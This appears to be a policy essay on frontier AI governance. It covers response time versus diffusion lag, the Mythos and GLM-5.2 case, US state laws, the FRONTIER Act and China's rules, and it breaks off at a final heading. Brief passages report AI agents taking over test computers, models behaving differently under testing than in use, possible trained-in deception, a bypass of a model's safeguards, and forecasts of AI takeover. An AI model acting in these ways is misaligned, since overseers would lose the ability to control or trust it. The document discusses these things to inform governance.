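# How quickly AI governance must respond, and which jurisdictions it should target

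## Who builds frontier AI, how it spreads, and where a government can act

AI governance is the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Much of the current debate concerns two questions about the most capable systems: how quickly a government must act once a dangerous ability appears, and which governments can act at all. The second question arises because a few companies in two countries build these systems, while people nearly everywhere use them.

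### What counts as a frontier model

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats frontier models as the most capable of these. Which models count as frontier changes quickly. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in mid-May 2026, and less than a month later the American developer Anthropic released a stronger model than its model on that list.

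Lawmakers need a more stable definition of frontier AI than "the best at the moment", and most have chosen a threshold based on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher, at 10^26. But a fixed threshold becomes less selective over time. At least 30 models had passed the EU threshold by June 2025, and Sexton cites a projection that 239 will exceed the 10^26 threshold by 2030, far too many to all count as frontier models. EU officials can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, regardless of its training compute.

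The choice of threshold even affects which countries count as builders. Schwab and colleagues leave out France and Canada because the estimated compute for models from their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, is below 10^26. Sexton's list, however, includes a Mistral model.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. A developer jurisdiction is a country, or a state within one, where such companies are based or train their models. The United States is one, and so is California, at least until Congress chooses preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. A user jurisdiction is a country or bloc whose people use frontier models but which builds none. By the compute test, every country except the United States and China is a user jurisdiction.

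### Concentration in two countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 50 notable AI models released in 2025 by organizations in the United States, 30 in China, 5 in South Korea, and one each in Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Companies made more than 90% of the total. "Notable" is a looser label than "frontier" because the research group Epoch AI, which keeps the underlying database, also selects models for historical importance or citations. The other countries' share is even smaller when the models are weighted by training compute. Poleg charted the same database up to August 2026 and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of that compute.

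Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which express all AI chips in terms of one widely used Nvidia processor. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI's figures for China imply a national total of around 2 million through 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using.

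OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost every leading AI chip. A government that cannot regulate a developer may therefore still be able to regulate one of its suppliers.

China's chip shortage has not made its models proportionally weaker. Stanford HAI reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. Shortly afterward, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a family of models whose history shows how a capability spreads from one company's servers to everyone's.

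### From training to free download

Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through services it controls. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. A closed model's abilities usually spread without its weights leaking, because other developers build models that can do the same things, and some of them publish the weights.

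Training determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits those capabilities. The developer's home government has the most power during training. It can use company law to require tests and reports, or to require a license for training. The developer can respond by moving to wherever the rules are weakest, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. Governments that control chips also have some power, and Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but these restrictions have gaps. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers are also generally allowed to rent computing power located outside China, according to Epoch AI. A user jurisdiction can do very little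 at this stage, because it has no authority over the company and usually none over the chips.

Internal use comes next. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic had first done an alignment assessment, which checks for signs that a model would act against its makers' intentions. A model at this stage is not yet on the market, so rules that set conditions of sale have little effect on it. Only a developer jurisdiction can easily require a company to disclose what it is doing internally. California's law partly does this by protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report serious incidents.

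Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. Because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws, the company gave selected partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, access for defensive security work. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* mentions one such flaw, in a widely used media library, that had gone unfixed for 16 years. On June 9, Anthropic released a related model, Claude Fable 5, to customers worldwide, with guardrails against certain cybersecurity and biology questions.

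More governments can regulate a closed model once it is released than at any other stage. Any country where the model has customers can set conditions of sale, and a jurisdiction with a large market can use those conditions to govern a foreign company's conduct. This is one form of extraterritorial reach, which means applying one jurisdiction's law to conduct or companies outside it. Few user jurisdictions have done this. Of the twenty that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

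The developer's own government can act more drastically and cut off a model's customers in every other country, as the US did three days after Fable 5 came out. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that researchers at Amazon had used the model to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On June 12 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Until then, American export controls had dealt with chips and tools rather than access to models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* noted. On June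 26 the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, and customers in other countries regained access to both models.

On June 16, the Chinese developer Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under a license that lets anyone use and alter the model. Willison (2026) noted in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that it had gone straight to the top of an independent ranking of open-weight models. Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance* reported that researchers found GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs with some additional prompting, though it trailed the American models on other tasks. The same prompting brought Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model already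 on sale, up to the same level, so the ability may not have been unique to Mythos.

Imitation changes which government can act, because American officials could give orders to Anthropic but not to Z.ai. Their remaining option is to restrict Z.ai's access to chips and rented computing power. Chinese officials can forbid a Chinese company to publish its model weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts were warning in July that Beijing might soon tighten its rules.

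After publication, that chance is gone too, and no government can recall the copies. Willison found nine companies offering GLM-5.2 through a single marketplace the day after its release. The download is 1.5 terabytes, so most people will use the full model on somebody else's servers. A government can still regulate the hosting companies on its territory, punish its own residents for misuse, and help hospitals or banks patch their software.

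### Response time and diffusion lag

Whether a government measure takes effect in time to work depends on response time and diffusion lag. Response time is the period from the first sign of a dangerous capability until a government measure against it is in force. Diffusion lag is the period from a capability's release in a closed model until it appears in a model outside the first developer's control, usually an open-weight one.

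The time a government takes to respond to an AI capability covers five steps. Officials have to notice the capability, which may depend on the developer telling them, and then decide that it warrants action. Someone has to draft a measure, and the measure has to enter into force, often after a grace period for companies to adjust. Finally, an authority with the necessary staff and technical evidence has to enforce it, because until then compliance is voluntary in practice.

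The two clocks start at different moments. Write *s* for the date of the first sign, *r* for the date of release, *R* for the response time and *D* for the diffusion lag. A measure lands before the capability has spread if

*s* + *R* < *r* + *D*, or equivalently *R* < *D* + (*r* − *s*).

The term in brackets is the warning a government can get from the period of internal use. For Mythos it was 42 days, if the start of internal use counts as the first sign. The diffusion lag was 70 days, from the April announcement to GLM-5.2, if that model really did match Mythos at finding bugs. A government that knew everything Anthropic knew would have had 112 days, while one that learned of Mythos from the newspapers would have had 70. The American order came on day 108. One case with a debatable match can't establish the usual lag, but it shows how much depends on the first step, which is noticing the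 model.

The order was quick because the Commerce Department used an existing kind of power in a new way. No legislature had to draft anything, and there was no grace period. Anthropic objected that officials were recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users after offering only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the model's safeguards.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

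New legislation is much slower. Technology tends to change faster than the law that governs it, which is known as the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant described it in 2011 in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, with robotics and biotechnology among the examples. Verfassungsblog's *The EU’s Pacing Problem* (2023) recounts how the EU's AI Act ran into the problem while it was still a bill. The European Commission's 2021 proposal dealt with systems designed for specific purposes and did not define general-purpose AI. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and in December 2023 negotiators were still arguing over whether to include frontier models.

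One remedy is to slow the technology down, which industry resists. The other is to speed up the law, for instance by letting a regulator change a statute's scope without a new act of parliament. That gives elected bodies less say and makes companies less certain what the law will require.

Speed would not be enough by itself. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life it is easy to control, but too little is known about its harms to control it well. By the time the harms are plain, so much has grown up around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early British royal commission that thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Passing laws faster would not have prevented that mistake. He advised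 preferring decisions that are easy to reverse.

By that standard, closed and open-weight releases differ greatly. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within a day and restored it in under three weeks. Z.ai could not do the same with its open-weight GLM-5.2 if someone found a serious danger in it. As a capability spreads, people also tend to learn more about it but have less control over it. Before training, officials can only guess what a model will do. The developer finds out during internal use, and outside testers and users find out after release. By then, a company in another country may be about to publish something similar.

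The questions of speed and jurisdiction are therefore hard to answer separately, because choosing a jurisdiction involves a guess, stated or not, about how long action will take. If a government can act within weeks, one company probably still holds the capability, and the relevant government is that company's own. If a measure takes three years, the capability will likely be on servers all over the world by then, and each country will be able to apply the measure only to the hosts and users within its reach.

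People hold five positions on the problem. Some want binding rules soon in the developer jurisdictions, because only laws there can apply before a model is released. Others want governments to hire experts and build testing bodies first, then regulate when the evidence shows what needs regulating. A third group expects large user jurisdictions to use market access to set terms for foreign developers, and hopes for a Brussels effect, in which EU rules spread abroad because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. A fourth assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread whatever the developer jurisdictions do, and would use the available time to prepare every country to withstand them. A fifth holds that national rules will always leave a gap somewhere, and that the United States, China and others have to agree on common limits.

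## The case for binding rules where frontier models are built

People who want binding rules in the jurisdictions where frontier models are built argue that the legal duty should fall on the developer, before release. Only a few companies can build these models. Training fixes most of what a model can do, and some dangers appear while it is still inside the company. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can take them back. Supporters also argue that only the developer's own government can send in inspectors and punish a company that refuses them.

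### How well the steps hold

The claim that few companies build frontier models is the easiest part of the case to defend. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten American firms at the frontier, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A regulator can get to know ten companies fairly well, but could not do the same with their customers.

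The claim about training is only roughly true. A tendency to deceive, for example, would develop during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the model's users would have little chance of detecting it. But they point out that a model's abilities increasingly depend on the software around it and on how much computing power it gets for each question. GLM-5.2, for instance, needed some extra prompting to match Mythos at finding bugs. A developer that tests a model before release may therefore miss abilities that outsiders later discover. The developer is still best placed to look for them, because it has the weights, the training records and the hardware.

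Some dangers involve no customer. A foreign government could steal a training method and use it to build its own model. An employee could sabotage the systems that keep a model in check, or a company could use a powerful model in the financial markets without ever selling it. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Wiblin (2026) mentions AI agents that took over the computers OpenAI was testing them on.

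Dangers of this kind can cause harm before there is a release to imitate, so the diffusion lag adds no time to respond. The condition for acting in time becomes *R* < *r* − *s*, and for Mythos *r* − *s* was 42 days. No legislature passes a law that quickly, so a law against these dangers has to exist before anyone knows which model it will apply to. Methodical supporters think this is the best reason for acting early, and it doesn't depend on any forecast.

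A foreign regulator can make documents and tests a condition of sale, so the home government isn't the only one that can act. But a foreign regulator can't enter an office in San Francisco, seize records there or protect an employee who reports a problem.

### Christiano's warning

Supporters cite forecasts to explain why the rules can't wait. The best-known recent one is from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, he said that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). A takeover here means that AI systems pursue their own goals and governments can no longer stop them. He saw a material risk of this even within six to 18 months.

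In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In Toronto, he said that any figure was a subjective opinion with no mathematical model behind it. He compared the odds to a coin flip if the industry built AI as fast as it could, but he expected the real risk to be much lower because he didn't think the industry would do so.

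Christiano cites a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, on which AI systems did acceptable work on fewer than 2% of the tasks a year ago and on about 40% now. He also said that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October than had been made in the previous decade. He thinks research on AI itself could speed up in the same way because it resembles mathematics, though he grants that it is messier and needs more computing power. He now puts the odds of sustained acceleration at about two in three, up from one in two a couple of months earlier, and describes the data as low-confidence.

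That estimate deserves weight as an informed guess by someone with unusual access. Even a 4% risk in a year would justify a good deal of regulation if the regulation reduced that risk. Christiano complained that the companies hold the key information. Three researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, had spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data that they could not publish. A disclosure law can partly address that problem, but it does much less to slow development, which Christiano thinks the industry should probably do now.

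If the forecast is right and the danger is at most three years away, a law that takes two years to pass and another year to take effect is nearly useless against it. Anyone who takes the forecast literally should focus more on existing laws and the powers officials already have than on the ideal law.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Any such law has to define what it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed covering companies, based on how much they spend, rather than models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science office, so the idea does not come from people who generally favor regulation.

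A trigger based on training compute can miss capable models and is hard to apply consistently. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved its answers by working on them for longer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Compute is also hard to count. It is unclear whether a failed training run that the company restarts should count twice, or whether the total should include compute that another model used to write training data. Two states could adopt the same threshold, answer these questions differently, and disagree about whether a given model is covered.

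A trigger based directly on dangerous properties has a worse defect, because it gives companies a reason not to look for those properties. Rules on uses avoid both problems, but they can burden small businesses. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that they read as possibly requiring a small business to write a risk management plan before advertising a job on social media.

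Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would answer for everything risky it does, including how it guards its secrets, vets its staff and uses its own models. American law already treats banks and insurers this way. Drug regulation works product by product, which suits a medicine that stays the same after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does.

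They expect the rule to go out of date more slowly because companies change more slowly than models do. A legislator with no technical training can follow which companies are spending $1 billion a year, and the list of those companies will probably grow far more slowly than the number of models above 10^26 operations.

Spending is also a proxy, though, and it can miss dangerous capabilities. As methods improve, a company may be able to reproduce last year's most dangerous ability for much less than $1 billion, and it would then face no duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators may have to adjust the trigger from time to time. Their proposal is a good way to supervise the companies that reach a capability first, but a poor way to catch those that later reproduce it for less.

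### What three states require

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. All three use both kinds of trigger. The laws cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the heavier duties apply only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

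The core duties are much the same in each. A large developer must write and publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that American bills usually define a catastrophe as at least 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bills cover help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most also cover loss of control over the model.

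California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and less for the most severe incidents, while New York gives them 72 hours. California's law also protects whistleblowers, unlike New York's. Both states only ask developers to disclose whether they used an independent evaluator, though both bills required outside audits at some point before the governors signed them. Illinois kept that requirement in SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

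Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full set of duties.

These laws are far weaker than the argument for regulating at the source would suggest. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS found no such requirement in any of the newer bills. The strictest proposals failed, and the ones that resembled what companies were already doing became law. The laws still have some value, because a company can no longer quietly drop its safety framework when a competitor gets ahead. But a nearly empty framework can still be legal. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) cites xAI's, which satisfies California's law with a brief description in general terms.

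Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, has a related worry that auditors in Illinois will compete to be the least troublesome, because developers will choose and pay them. Detailed conflict-of-interest rules could prevent this, but SB 315 doesn't explicitly give any agency the power to write them. It is also unclear whether a state government could run a technical auditing program for companies based in California, whereas the federal government has the staff and experience for that kind of work.

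### The federal bills and preemption

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In return, it would have blocked for three years state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

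Bullock called this the best federal framework yet proposed but opposed passing it as written. No earlier preemption statute had used the phrase "specifically regulating", and Bullock expected courts to judge state laws by their practical effect rather than their wording, and so to strike down many that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. They would almost certainly have struck down Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. He was more concerned about losing the laws that states might otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI became more dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also objected.

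The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Obernolte introduced on July 23. It has three tiers, and the upper two owe something to the idea of regulating companies by what they spend:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
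| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly independent audit; report on risks from internal use every three months |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over 36 months | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

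The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, which no state official can do. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewals would require new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day. By default, an order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. This power is much closer to what the developer-jurisdiction argument calls for, and it would replace improvised measures such as the June export order with a procedure that includes a hearing and a right to go to court.

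One provision, which fits poorly with the rest, would let the official in charge raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but not lower them. If dangerous models become cheaper to build, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the draft's. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing laws SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets, despite the word "new". The Act also drops the draft's three-year limit, so the preemption would be permanent.

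Its timing is the more serious problem. The bill sets no delay for preemption, so the state duties would become unenforceable on the day it became law. Developers would have to publish reports on new models from the start. But the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and safety frameworks and audits would not be due for a year. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules for verification organizations, the largest developers would not need to hire one until at least 18 months after enactment.

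Nobody yet knows how these organizations would measure safety, either. Applicants for a license would have to propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the official in charge would decide whether those were adequate. Congress could therefore remove California's working, if modest, rules while the federal ones still depended on tests that nobody had designed. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stand until their federal replacements are ready, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds the legal objection that nothing in the bill ties the preemption to the federal duties, so a court could strike down the transparency requirements, perhaps on free-speech grounds, and leave the ban on state laws in place.

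Both problems look fixable with a sentence or two. The disagreement about whether states should be able to go further than Congress is harder to settle. Obernolte and Trahan presented the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, and the technology industry agrees. The industry trade group CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about AI adoption and covers state AI laws of every kind, of which legislatures enacted 131 in 2025. It is therefore weak evidence about three frontier laws that apply to a handful of companies and largely repeat one another. The patchwork would become a real burden if states began to count compute differently or require incompatible audits.

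However, states have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A weak federal law that blocked state laws could stay in place for years while the technology advanced. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill failed after the White House opposed it, told a panel on December 1 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

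Trahan has since moved toward the states' side. On November 19 her office published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unreleased ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on. A floor would remove the worst danger of preemption, but also most of what the industry hoped to gain from a federal law.

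As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, but at the end of November the bill was being rewritten. If it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will be short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump, whose administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

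### The other developer jurisdiction

If only a home government can inspect a developer, no US federal or California law will give regulators access to the records of a Beijing company such as Z.ai. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer includes any entity in "interstate or foreign commerce", so its text might cover a Chinese company with American customers. American officials could fine the company or bar it from the market, but they could not check what it was doing with a model before release. On this view, the duty to regulate Z.ai falls on the Chinese government.

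China regulates its developers, in some ways more strictly than any American state does. Its main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. A company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. It must use lawfully obtained training data and keep its output in line with "core socialist values". A company that finds illegal content must stop the model from generating it, retrain the model if necessary, and report the matter. Inspectors can require the company to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

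Beijing therefore has the power to inspect and compel that the argument requires, and it uses that power before a public launch, but mostly to check for other risks. A 2024 technical standard that companies use to prepare for the security assessment lists 31 risks to test for, in areas such as political content, discrimination, trade secrets and unreliable answers. The *Interim Measures* also exempt organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover internal use, where American supporters of early rules see some of the worst dangers. It is less clear whether publishing weights for anyone to download counts as offering a service.

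Lau and colleagues noted that Washington's remaining leverage is over hardware, and that on November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. The rule may slow a Chinese company down, but it does not show whether the company's next model is safe.

How much this weakens the case for American rules depends on the danger. Rules against theft, sabotage or loss of control inside an American company protect people whether or not China has similar ones, at least while that company's models are the most capable. But if a Chinese developer publishes a model with the same dangerous ability ten weeks after the American one, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.2, an American rule against misuse delays the danger by roughly ten weeks.

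## The case for building government capacity first and regulating on evidence

Congress could pass the FRONTIER Act before anyone has designed the tests that its verification organizations are supposed to run. People who want to build government capacity first think this is the wrong order. They want governments to start now by hiring experts, collecting information from developers and learning to test models, and to write detailed rules once evidence shows which dangers need them.

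### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". The best models improve significantly from month to month, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench useless or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report, which had advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, doesn't recommend either course.

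Safety tests predict real behavior poorly. Many benchmarks fail to measure the ability they are meant to, and models increasingly behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

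Waiting won't produce better evidence by itself, because AI companies hold much of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) therefore distinguishes between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Officials who know little about a risk may have good reason to postpone a ban, but their ignorance is also a reason to require disclosure at once.

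Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would help governments learn more, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. None of them requires a government to decide in advance which risks are real. By their count, the United States had fully adopted only one as of February 2025, a government AI institute. State laws on frontier AI have since added a few more.

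They also warn that calls for more evidence can be a way to stall. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Five of the 17 people who signed a prominent 2024 appeal for evidence-based AI policy had commercial ties that the appeal did not disclose. Those ties don't make the argument wrong, but anyone who wants more evidence before regulating should be able to say how the government will get it.

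### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, which Winter directs.

The case for building government capacity first rests on four assumptions. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, is a real possibility within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them. The third is that some government oversight is inevitable because the technology will matter for national security. The fourth is that building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments can't wait until the systems exist to start.

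The last assumption makes the case urgent, because someone who accepted only the other three could still prefer to wait. An agency can't recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and work out how to handle trade secrets in the middle of an emergency. American and European agencies are already struggling to hire, partly because companies can pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think that is still far too little.

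This capacity would shorten some parts of a government's response time. Trained staff who received regular reports from developers would notice a dangerous capability sooner, decide faster whether it mattered, and be ready to enforce a measure, but they would not make a legislature draft or pass a law any faster.

Winter and Bullock oppose adopting strict rules now, such as a licensing system that allows only models already proven safe. They doubt that restricting developers in democracies would make a catastrophe less likely, since research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. They also think governments predict technology badly and struggle to abandon rules they have adopted. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released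 a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model. An agency could have updated the threshold much faster than the legislature.

Their own proposals are mostly about information and people:

- Developers would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive information to a federal agency. Auditors would later check both the policies and the companies' compliance. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, by Winter and Bullock's estimate. The government dropped it after President Trump revoked the order behind it.
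- Federal law would protect employees who report a serious danger to public safety, even if their company has broken no law.
- Congress would give CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI models, a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate.
- Agencies would set voluntary security standards to prevent the theft of model weights, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
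- Governments would pay experts more, and might keep a reserve corps of people from industry to call on in a crisis.
- Agencies and allied governments would set up secure ways to share what they learn about models.

The proposal is radical in how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They argue that the stakes justify almost any amount of money, even for a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing. This argument is too quick, because skilled evaluators are scarcer than money, and an evaluator who works on a measure with a 5% chance of success can't work on a better one. Legislators' attention is also limited, so governments would still have to choose between measures. Winter and Bullock call hiring the most important part of building capacity, and they call information-gathering a top priority, but they say little about what governments should give up for either.

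The strategy works best in developer jurisdictions. Winter and Bullock prefer the federal government to the states because states generally lack the staff to handle detailed confidential reports. They expect Europe to learn less than the United States because most frontier developers are American. Testing expertise depends less on location. Britain is a user jurisdiction by the compute test, but its institute evaluates frontier models before release and shares results with CAISI. However, a developer with no legal duty to cooperate can stop cooperating.

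### What the Audio Home Recording Act shows

Winter and Bullock's main historical example of a law that came too early is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Sony had introduced digital audio tape in 1987, and record companies feared that consumers would use it to make endless perfect copies. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) describes Congress's compromise. Manufacturers had to pay 2% of the price of each digital recorder into a royalty fund and include a system that blocked copies of copies. In return, consumers could copy music for noncommercial use without being sued.

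Digital tape never caught on with consumers. They copied music on their computers instead, and then MP3 players arrived. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, O'Scannlain (1999) ruled for a federal appeals court that the Audio Home Recording Act did not cover an early player called the Rio, because it copied files from computer hard drives, which the Act's definition of a digital musical recording left out. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from Winter and Bullock's institute, quotes the court's admission that this reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

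Winter and Bullock blame the arrival of the personal computer, but personal computers were common well before 1992, and Congress wrote an exclusion for them into the law. Authors Alliance argues that any technologist could have told Congress that digital music would not stay on dedicated music devices. In *Everything You Want*, Bambauer (2024) treats the Act as a case of legislative capture, in which an industry obtains a law made to its specifications. On either account, Congress could have avoided the mistake with information available at the time.

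The example therefore supports hiring experts better than it supports waiting. Waiting doesn't guarantee good drafting either. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also covers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose key wording dates from 1996, when computers were already familiar. Read literally, that wording made it a crime to break a website's terms of service. The home recording law also did only modest damage. Its royalty fund was empty by 2015, but the law did not keep MP3 players off the market, and a useless rule does much less harm than one that blocks a valuable technology.

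### Permissionless innovation

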